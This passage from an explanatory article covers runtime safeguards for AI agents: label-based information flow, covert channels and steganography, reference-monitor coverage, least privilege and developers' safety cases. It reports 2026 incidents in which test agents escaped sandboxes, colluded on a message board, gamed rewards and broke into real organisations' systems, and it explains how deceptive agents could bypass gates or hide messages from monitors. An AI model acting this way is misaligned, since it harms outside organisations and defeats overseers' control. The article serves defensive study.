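Labels also have to stay attached to data between tasks. For example, an agent might store an invoice with a fraudulent account number on Monday, and the user might ask it to pay that invoice on Tuesday. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, keeps the original labels on stored results and shows the planning model only a description of them. No attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded with SPA's label checks on, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information, which the source labels restrict.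 Girrens and Wang exclude from their scope alignment failures that arise independently of information flow.

### A guarantee that a computer has checked

Garby and colleagues developed LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. Every value in a program has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. If a program makes a decision based on secret data, everything it does as a result also counts as secret. They proved their main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their Lean code also contains the interpreter that runs the agent.

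The main theorem compares two runs that differ only in secret data. Let μ(*r*) and ν(*r*) be the probabilities that each run ends in a result *r*, as far as somebody without access to the secret can tell. The theorem states that some third set of numbers ω(*r*) satisfies

μ(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) and ν(*r*) ≤ ω(*r*) for every *r*, with all the ω(*r*) adding up to at most 1.

If both runs always finish, the probabilities in μ and ν each add up to 1. Then μ and ν must both equal ω, so the observer learns nothing from the result. If a run sometimes fails to finish, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the difference is the chance that the program runs forever or that an error or a label check stops it.

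The theorem is "termination-insensitive" because it lets the secret influence this missing part. It does limit how much the finished results can differ:

½ × the sum of |μ(*r*) − ν(*r*)| ≤ the average of the two missing parts.

Suppose a check stops the program 10% of the time for customers who are ill and never for anyone else. The left side is then at most 5%. An observer who can tell that the program stopped may still learn up to one bit (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per run.

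Leaking one bit may be tolerable once, but an agent that can retry without limit could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries failed programs. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, retries on made-up data before it has seen any real data, then writes a final program that runs once. The theorem also compares only final results, so it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from how long the program takes.

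### Results on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 tasks with 9 attacks each and ran every combination three times with each of three models, for 1,296 runs in total. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both of the same combination, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a file whose contents an attacker has replaced. The user had authorised the agent to follow the file, and labels can't distinguish a real bill from a fake one in the same place.

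The score of 1,294 out of 1,296 somewhat overstates how well the label checks were tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain, and planning before reading outside data is generally enough to stop such attacks. The other 47 combinations are the real test of the labels, and Randori resisted 421 of the 423 attacks in them.

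The table gives the results for MiMo-v2.5, the one model that the researchers tested in all four setups.

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, unable to mark outside data as trusted | 26 of 48 (54%) | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without its policy checks | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with its policy checks | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

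Randori completed nearly as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, so label checks don't have to make an agent much less useful. But the 48 runs cover only 16 different tasks, and the margins of error are more than 20 percentage points either way. Randori's policies are also less strict than CaMeL's, which may explain part of its lead over CaMeL with checks. The second row is easier to explain, because some tasks require the agent to act on a file from outside, and Randori can complete them only by marking the file's contents as trusted.

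### Does the guarantee cover a deceptive model?

The theorem treats a model as a list of probabilities, one for each possible reply to each possible conversation. The proof assumes nothing about these probabilities, so it covers a model that lies, plans ahead or tries to send hidden signals. Garby and colleagues conclude that even a fully compromised model has to comply with the policy if its program never marks outside data as trusted. A second theorem shows that marking data as trusted can't expose secrets, because it changes only the label that records the data's source. LLMbda's guarantee for secrecy therefore holds regardless of the agent's goals, as the daily cap does for payments.

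The guarantee holds only if the developer labels every source correctly and puts a check on every tool that could do harm. The theorem also uses the same list of probabilities for both runs, so it protects only secrets that reach the model as labelled data, not secrets the model learned in training. The list depends only on the current conversation, so the theorem also wouldn't cover a model that could carry information over from another customer's conversation by some hidden route.

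The guarantee is much weaker for harms that don't involve a secret. Randori's planning model writes its program before it has read any outside data, so the values it puts in the program count as trusted. The payment tool requires a trusted recipient, and the password tool requires a trusted new password. A deceptive planner could meet both requirements by inventing the account number or password. It could also mark any outside data as trusted, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the basic design prevents this. Labels protect the user from outsiders who try to control the agent, but not from a planner with its own goal, which already controls the agent. An operator worried about such a planner still needs exact rules, such as a list of approved recipients or a cap.

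*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) moves some of the power to allow exceptions outside the model. It treats the model as untrusted, so the model can't grant itself an exception when a call fails a label check. A person, a fixed rule or another model has to approve that exact call, within limits the operator set in advance, and the approval doesn't carry over to the next call. When the approver is a person or a model, the operator is again relying on fallible judgement.

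APPA also handles tools that read and send data in a single call. If a tool fetches a confidential ledger and emails it, a check on what the agent has already read would find nothing secret, so APPA checks the labels that the agent's data would have after the read. In 1,320 test runs with APPA on, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues don't claim noninterference in general, and their guarantee doesn't cover timing.

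### Covert channels

Timing is a well-known gap in guarantees of this kind. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data being passed to the program's owner. According to the paper, there will generally be no sign that the data has leaked.

Some leak paths are obvious, such as files that the program writes. Others are outputs that the customer expects, such as a bill, whose amount the program could adjust to encode a message. Lampson also described covert channels, which carry information although nobody meant them for communication. For example, one program can vary a computer's load while another measures it. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that conveys information by when something happens.

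An operator can't always close such a channel but can sometimes limit how much it carries. Suppose a gate allows the assistant to send the contractor only one of eight fixed replies. One choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so each reply carries at most

log₂ 8 = 3 bits,

and a hundred replies carry at most 300. This limit holds for any agent, even one that has agreed on a code with the contractor. It is also easy to enforce, because the gate only has to compare each reply with a list and count how many it has sent.

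Three hundred bits is still enough to leak small secrets. A ten-digit account number takes about 33 bits, so an agent could send one in 12 replies. A single bit can reveal whether a customer is ill. The limit therefore works best for large secrets, such as a customer database, and when the operator also caps the number of replies.

The calculation has to include everything the recipient can observe. If the agent can also stay silent, it has nine options. If it can also choose the minute within an hour when it replies, it has 8 × 60 + 1 = 481 options.

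| What the agent can choose each time | Options | Most that 100 occasions can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight replies | 8 | 300 bits |
| One of eight replies, or silence | 9 | 317 bits |
| One of eight replies in any minute of an hour, or silence | 481 | 891 bits |
| Any text of 1,000 letters and spaces | 27^1000 | About 475,000 bits |

The gate could remove the choice of minute by sending every reply on the hour, but free text has no similar remedy. Text that has to read naturally carries less information than the table's last row shows, but no exact rule defines "naturally", and a length limit alone leaves room for a large secret. FIDES treats the capacity of free text as unlimited for this reason.

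Fixed answers also limit what an untrusted document can do to an agent. In APPA, a temporary copy of the agent can read the document and return one answer from a fixed list, so hostile instructions in the document can't reach the main agent as text. A short list limits how much information passes through, but the copy can still pick a false answer.

### Messages that look innocent

In at least some experiments, language models have been able to hide information in text that looks ordinary, a practice called steganography. Researchers have also found that models can collude, meaning they cooperate in ways their operators would reject.

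In the best case for a deceptive agent, emails with a hidden message are exactly as likely to contain any given wording as innocent ones. The ratio in the Neyman–Pearson argument is then 1 for every email, so no judge that reads each message alone can do better than chance. For example, a judge that catches 98% of the hidden messages also blocks 98% of the innocent emails.

Real hidden messages may not be this hard to detect. If an agent chooses slightly unusual words, a judge that compares hundreds of the agent's emails might detect a pattern that no single email shows. But the operator can't assume that the judge will check for the right pattern, especially if the agent and the recipient have agreed on a code.

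Labels can help here because a gate can check them without understanding the message. If an agent has read a secret file, its next email gets the file's label whether it contains the secret openly, in code or not at all. The gate then blocks the email if the recipient isn't allowed to read the file. Steganography therefore doesn't help the agent get the secret past the gate, but the gate also blocks many harmless emails.

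The protection ends if somebody removes the label. If a reviewer reads a summary of the file, finds nothing confidential in it, and approves it for release, the reviewer also releases anything hidden in it. An operator who needs to release information regularly could have the agent fill in a form with a few fixed options, since the number of options limits how much the agent can hide.

### An information barrier between two agents

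Banks often have to keep the staff who advise companies on takeovers apart from the staff who trade shares, because a trader who knows about a planned takeover could profit from it. Kaptein and colleagues consider a bank that uses an agent on each side of this barrier. Suppose that three things happen:

1. The advisory agent reads a file about a planned takeover, which its job permits.
2. It asks the trading agent to summarise the bank's position in the target company's shares. Both agents may delegate work to each other.
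3. The trading agent looks up the position and sends the summary, using data that it is allowed to read.

Neither agent has broken its own rules, but the advisory agent now has information from both sides of the barrier. The trading agent may also have learned from the request which company to watch. Its record shows only an ordinary request and answer. This can happen without collusion, but colluding agents could also do it deliberately. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling delegated work, cites earlier research in which access control alone appeared insufficient to prevent leaks between agents.

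Kaptein and colleagues' record, which all of a company's agents share, can prevent this. Once an agent has read data from one side of the barrier, the gate blocks any action by that agent that involves the other side. This rule stops the advisory agent at step 2. It is exact if somebody has labelled the data correctly, but it blocks harmless requests too, such as asking the trading agent when the stock exchange opens.

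A record of which agent has read what can still miss an indirect route. The advisory agent might send its request to a scheduling agent, which forwards it to the trading agent. The scheduling agent has never opened the takeover file, so a rule based only on what each agent has read would let it contact both sides. Lampson anticipated this kind of problem when he wrote that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the second program must be confined too.

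Tracking provenance, meaning where each piece of information came from, closes this route. In FORGE, the gate built by Palumbo and colleagues, the record of what influenced each action extends through messages between agents. If the trading agent then tries to buy shares, the record contains the chain

takeover file → advisory agent's request → scheduling agent's message → order to buy shares.

A rule can block the order because the order depends on the takeover file, even though the trading agent never opened that file. The gate can still allow the trading agent's other orders if they come from separate conversations that none of this information has reached. Tracking provenance can therefore catch more violations than recording what each agent reads, and it can also block fewer harmless actions. Within one conversation, though, a single message from the advisory side restricts everything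 the trading agent does afterwards.

Other systems reduce this drawback or extend the tracking. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a multi-agent version of CaMeL that sends trusted instructions through one channel and tool data through another, so the receiving agent can plan its work without reading the data. SafeFlow, another system in the survey, labels tasks and the agents' internal states as well as their messages.

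*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a design in which the network verifies where a message came from and attaches the source as a label, which the receiving agent checks before it does anything sensitive. A deceptive agent could skip the check, so a gate outside the agent needs to do it.

Even a complete record of messages may not cover every way two agents can communicate. Agents that share a folder can signal through file names, and agents that share a computer can signal through how long their jobs take. An operator can label the folder and treat every file name as a message, but delays are harder to label. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee that FORGE enforces a policy holds only if FORGE's record faithfully describes every event and connection the policy depends on, and an agent's choice of when to start a job may not appear in that record as a message.

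## Whether every action reaches the check

An agent can send a signal through the timing of a job without any gate recording it, and larger actions can escape a gate too. Suppose the email-and-payments assistant also has a web browser. If it logs in to the bank's website and makes a transfer there, the gate on the payment tool never receives the proposal. The gate still guarantees that

transfers through the payment tool ≤ cap,

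but the supplier also receives whatever the assistant pays through the browser, and nothing limits that amount.

Judges have the same problem. If a share *u* of violations never reaches the judge, and the judge misses a share *m* of the rest, the overall miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

With *m* at 2% and *u* at 10%, the overall miss rate is almost 12%. A careless agent may use the unchecked route only occasionally, but a deceptive agent can use it for every violation, which raises *u* to 100%.

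### Four demands on a reference monitor

Security engineers now usually divide the requirements for a reference monitor, which go back to the 1972 Air Force study, into four.

| Demand | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| No program can bypass the monitor | The daily cap limits only some of the transfers |
| The system invokes the monitor for every relevant operation | A tool that nobody connected to the label checks can send secret data out |
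| No program can tamper with the monitor | An agent resets its running total and gets a new allowance |
| People can analyse and test the monitor completely | Nobody knows whether the gate applies the rule that its developer intended |

Ray's theorem, Schneider's automata and the secrecy proof for LLMbda all assume that the first three demands are met. Meeting the fourth provides the evidence that a real gate behaves like the one in the proof.

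To bypass a monitor, an agent has to find a way around it. If the system never invokes the monitor for some operation, the agent can perform that operation unchecked without having to find a bypass. Both kinds of failure occurred in the incidents of July 2026.

A few lines of code can enforce the daily cap, and a person can check every line. Nobody can check a language model with billions of parameters that way, so a model used as a judge doesn't meet the fourth demand even if the agent can't avoid it. Ordinary software often falls short too. Microsoft designed Windows NT around a reference monitor, but it is unclear whether anyone has independently verified that the monitor meets these demands.

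### Checks that an agent can skip

Suppose a developer tells the assistant to look up its remaining allowance with a separate tool before every payment. A careless assistant may forget, and a deceptive one can skip the check whenever it would block a payment. If the payment tool itself rejects transfers above the cap, neither assistant can skip the check.

Many agent frameworks run their checks automatically, but inside the agent's own process. Kaptein and colleagues regard such checks as self-regulation, because an operator can't audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. An agent that can write code could also bypass the checks on the official email tool by writing its own function for sending email.

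If an agent can act only through a fixed list of tools, the developer can put a check on each one. Code execution lets the agent do anything that the computer's files, network connection and credentials allow, so the developer has to restrict the computer as well as the tools. For example, the bank could accept payments only with a credential that the gate holds and the agent can't read. The agent could still write a program that requests a transfer, but the bank would refuse the request.

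Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most agents in companies did not have unrestricted code execution. However, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex routinely run commands.

### Fifteen paths and eight positions

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths that an agent's decision can take to its effect. The paths start from the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. For example, the harness can call a tool on a remote server, start another program, open a network connection directly or hand a job to a scheduler. The paper then works out which paths a gate covers from each of eight positions, counting "no gate" as one of the eight.

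| Position of the gate | Paths it always checks | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full content of those requests |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | The same |
| The same, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway | 3 | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
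| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File paths, network addresses and the history of each process |

Coverage of some other paths depends on how the developer connects the system's parts. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, for example, a gate in the harness covers that work only if the second agent shares the harness or inherits its settings.

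Gates outside the kernel all miss the same five paths, so combining them doesn't help. These paths include programs that keep running after the tool call that started them has ended, and file operations that a tool's own code performs directly. A gate in the kernel can cover nearly everything, but it gets much less information about each action. It might record that a program connected to the bank, but not the recipient or the amount, so it couldn't enforce the daily cap. It also records the activity of programs unrelated to the agent.

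These limits suggest dividing the work. A kernel rule could block every connection to the bank except the gateway's, and the gateway could then apply the cap.

Toyoda and colleagues tested the positions by replaying the same 15 actions each time, without a model. Seven of the actions were tool calls. They compared each gate's records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel. A permission system and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, a gate in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because it had no hooks for them. The two arrangements combined would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not test that combination.

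The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than measurement. The list of paths may also be incomplete. "Checked" means only that an action reached a gate, whether or not the gate's output was correct.

A low count in the table doesn't always mean poor protection. The researchers place CaMeL, FIDES, FORGE and APPA inside the harness, where a gate always checks five paths. If an agent can't run code and has only the tools the system controls, most of the remaining paths may not exist for it, but many do exist for a coding agent with a command line.

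### A sandbox with one opening

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The tests ran in sandboxes without internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal package service, which had internet access to download packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet and to exchange messages. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

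The package service had become part of the boundary, although it was meant to distribute software, not to contain agents. It was also far more complex than a monitor simple enough to analyse completely. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation group's staff and a Redwood Research contractor, describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a shared message board.

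The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tests. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Some agents noted that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. OpenAI attributes this behaviour to the models gaming rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. None of this requires a hidden long-term plan, but an agent with one could have used the same opening.

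OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though this estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI studied the incident while improving its monitoring. One team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

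### An internet connection that nobody had closed

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. All six used test environments from an outside company, Irregular. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

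The models therefore had no barrier to break through. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two organisations Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's models had also used Irregular's environment, and OpenAI (2026) announced on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. In the UK AISI incident, by contrast, the institute had deliberately left internet access on.

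Anthropic's first search missed a January 2026 incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while preparing transcripts for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A search this large is useful evidence, but it depends on the reviewing model, which could have accepted a false claim that a target was simulated.

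### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that account in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness.

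The new explanation comes partly from replays of the incidents with altered evidence. As in the replays of the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 acted much as before when Anthropic made it clearer that its surroundings were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, given single tool results without the history, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

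Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic at first cited this as a hopeful sign. But in replays from that point in the run, the model stopped only about 5% of the time.

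An accurate prompt would have solved most of the problem if the models had simply been misinformed, but it can't replace a closed connection if they tend to interpret evidence in whatever way lets them continue.

Anthropic also tested which of its checks would have stopped the three incidents it reported in July. Auto mode's classifier would have stopped two, and a new classifier for sandbox escapes caught the conduct reliably. The filters against cyber misuse on its public models would have stopped all three, but Anthropic switches them off for these tests because they would block the tests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had useful checks that weren't running where they were most likely to be needed.

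### What the companies changed

Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to allow connections only to the model unless a test needs more. Testers should also first have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that the task has a solution, because agents often look beyond the permitted area when it doesn't.

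Testers should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that no access exists. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls so that compromising a single program or service isn't enough to reach the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all training and tests that use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

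### Permissions that an agent never receives

An agent can't misuse a permission it doesn't have. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, which says that each part of a system should hold only the rights its job requires. If the assistant's credentials can't delete customer records, no judge has to decide whether a deletion is justified, and the assistant gains nothing by predicting the judge's errors. This works as long as the system that holds the records enforces the limit.

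Tests of planted instructions don't measure whether a defence follows this principle. When the agent ignores an attack, the test counts a success for the defence, even if the defence would have allowed the harmful call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested five defences on calls that the agent had never made. It used AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks to create 3,551 different calls, only some of which the tasks required.

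In one task, the agent must read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment to $1,200. The call that changes the rent payment is necessary. A call that redirects another regular payment to a stranger is not, although it uses the same tool. Reading an unrelated file is also unnecessary, but much less harmful. The researchers gave unnecessary calls weights of 1, 3, 9 or 27 according to their potential harm, and defined

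open privilege = weight of the unnecessary calls allowed ÷ weight of all unnecessary calls.

If a defence receives one unnecessary read with a weight of 1 and one payment to a stranger with a weight of 27, allowing only the read gives a score of 1/28 (about 4%), and allowing only the payment gives 27/28 (about 96%).

The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policies. CaMeL and auto mode appeared earlier. Of the other systems, Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would allow each call, AC4A writes one policy per task, and Progent updates its policy as the task proceeds.

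| Defence | Open privilege | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The differences among the first four are too small to rank them reliably. But the agent's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent than with AC4A, though both left almost the same amount of privilege open. So a strict defence doesn't have to prevent much useful work. Progent's updates help because they can narrow a permission once the agent has found the file or payment it needs. When Sharma and colleagues switched the updates off, open privilege rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls that Progent allowed barely changed.

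The researchers also tested two simple lists for comparison. One allowed only the tools that each task needed, but with any arguments, and left 35.5% of the privilege open. The other, which they wrote from the known solutions, also fixed the arguments and left 0.2% open. Least privilege therefore has to cover arguments such as recipients and amounts, as well as the choice of tools. A developer can't write the second list for a new task without knowing the solution.

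Auto mode scored higher partly because it tries to block dangerous actions, not every action that a task doesn't require. The researchers also had to instruct its agent to propose each call, and the agent issued only 3,150 of the 3,551 calls. Across all the defences, AgentDojo's checks could confirm only 27% of the labels that marked calls as necessary or unnecessary, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules.

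A score of 8% is an average over many possible calls, and a deceptive agent may need only one. Permission Assistant, which had the lowest score in the table, would have allowed every call needed for 25 of the 609 planted attacks. A model also decided these permissions, and when the researchers repeated the test with identical prompts, 2% to 9% of each defence's decisions changed. A fixed limit on the assistant's credentials doesn't vary in this way, but it can't adapt to the task.

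### The cost of keeping the boundary closed

After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt its package service, removed exposed credentials and tightened access. The agents regained internet access on July 8, the day OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuild as complete. The changes had closed the known routes to the internet, but not every route. Removing the service entirely would have prevented agents from installing software that some tasks needed.

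The wider repairs took staff and time away from other work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a security drive that began in April, before the incidents came to light.

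The repairs need checking again whenever the system changes. ActPlane, the kernel gate in the guardscope tests, worked on one version of the Linux kernel but failed to load on two others that Toyoda and colleagues tried, so an operator who updates the operating system has to check that the gate still runs. New features also need checking, because a browser gives the payments assistant a second way to pay, and a second agent may not inherit the first one's restrictions.

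A more capable model can also get through a boundary that stopped earlier models, even when nobody has changed the software. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident, but its agents still found unknown flaws. An operator therefore has to retest the sandbox with each new model before giving that model work that depends on the sandbox.

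## How much a developer's safety case can rest on runtime checks

A successful sandbox test is one piece of evidence in the argument that a model is safe enough to use. In aviation and nuclear power, companies set out such arguments in safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as comprehensive, structured and evidence-based. OpenAI wants developers to complete structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It still calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

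A developer can give three reasons why a model won't cause a catastrophe by its own actions: it isn't inclined to, it lacks the ability, or people and software would catch or stop it in time. Runtime checks support the third reason, as does monitoring that reviews actions after they take effect. The weaker the first two reasons are, the more the safety case depends on runtime checks. Anthropic's risk reports show how the balance among the three reasons changed over ten months.

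| Report | Main models covered | Role of monitoring and blocking | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | One of four supports | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Part of one of two pillars | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Reduces the harm that misalignment would cause | Low |

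### October 2025: a model too weak to hide

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a practice exercise. Anthropic's safety policy requires a full argument about misalignment once a model passes a capability threshold, and Opus 4 had not passed it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues call the document a risk report because it estimates the existing risk without arguing that the risk is below a set level.

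The pilot relied mainly on what Opus 4 couldn't do. Anthropic judged the model unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and unable to reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic also considered it unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, and said it resembled earlier models that had caused no such harm. Monitoring and security, which Anthropic called "incomplete but nontrivial", provided further support. They included automated reviews of how staff used Claude Code and checks on proposed code changes. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of these supports could increase the risk substantially.

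Three tests measured whether Opus 4 could do harm without being obvious about it. In one, the model had an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor tried to catch the side task. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it always mentioned the side task, so it was easy to catch. Anthropic was not highly confident that its tests had brought out the model's full ability. The tests are also better evidence of Opus 4's weakness than of the monitor's strength, so the result can't be applied to a more capable model.

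METR saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, questioned Anthropic's staff and received additional unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low but suggests that Anthropic may have been overconfident about the reliability of monitoring. A model that can't hide a complicated plan might still have simple misaligned thoughts that it never writes down. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4 and didn't think it led to significant risk. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same risk rating, "very low but not negligible".

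### April 2026: fewer limits on the model

Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue that the model failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. Staff also used it widely as an autonomous agent, which gave it the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the report considers.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) divides the safety argument into two parts. For a catastrophe to follow, the model must attempt a harmful action and succeed. Evidence about the model's alignment helps show whether it would make the attempt, and monitoring and security affect whether the attempt would succeed. Some of these safeguards review records after the event, while others block actions, including sandboxes, classifiers and protection for the model's weights.

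The two pillars partly overlap. Tests of how well the model can act covertly contribute to both, and the evidence about alignment includes monitoring during training. If the model could hide misconduct from monitors, Anthropic would have less reason to believe either that it was well behaved or that it would be caught if it wasn't.

Anthropic tested its monitoring of reinforcement learning by attacking one key component rather than the whole system. It admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

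A clean record would be little evidence of safety if a model were avoiding detection, because it might do nothing harmful for months, or only harmful things that nobody noticed. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility but considers it very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because it would have expected to see clumsier failures first. It gives this argument from past models less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger advance than previous releases.

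### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) replaces the two pillars with eight claims. As the blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds and, for each kind, treats the risk as

chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Monitoring and blocking reduce the last factor. Anthropic considers safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from unknown misalignment that appears across many contexts. Its safety case depends less on this weaker claim because it also considers that kind of misalignment very unlikely to exist.

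Anthropic and OpenAI test monitors that review records with synthetic attacks, which are records constructed to contain harmful actions. A high detection rate on these is useful evidence that a monitor works, but a deceptive agent could choose actions that the monitor is more likely to miss.

Anthropic reasoned that the eight claims supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating reflects reduced confidence in the argument more than a new estimate of how much harm the models would do. Neither rating is a number, so nobody can calculate how far the risk rose.

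The reduced confidence seems justified. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions only when it searched old test records after OpenAI's disclosure, and thezvi asks whether Anthropic would notice other misconduct. Those intrusions happened during external cybersecurity tests, so they don't measure how well Anthropic monitors the agents its own staff use. But the August report also discloses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, so no detection rate applied to them.

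Several of the claims depend on the first one, that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic accepts that many of the others would fail if this one were false. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has such capabilities. If it does, the chance of a catastrophic attempt is 10% and the attempt succeeds 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the figures are 1% and 5%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of an attempt is 1.45% and the success rate is 8.75%, which multiply to about 0.13%. But the actual risk is

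0.05 × 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.45%,

more than three times as high. Almost nine-tenths of it comes from the unlikely case in which both parts of the argument fail together.

METR's outside review was narrower this time. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

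### Testing safeguards against an opponent

Research on AI control aims to develop safety measures that hold even if a model is trying to defeat them. METR applies a similar standard to OpenAI's monitoring, which it says must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" by OpenAI's own agents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*.

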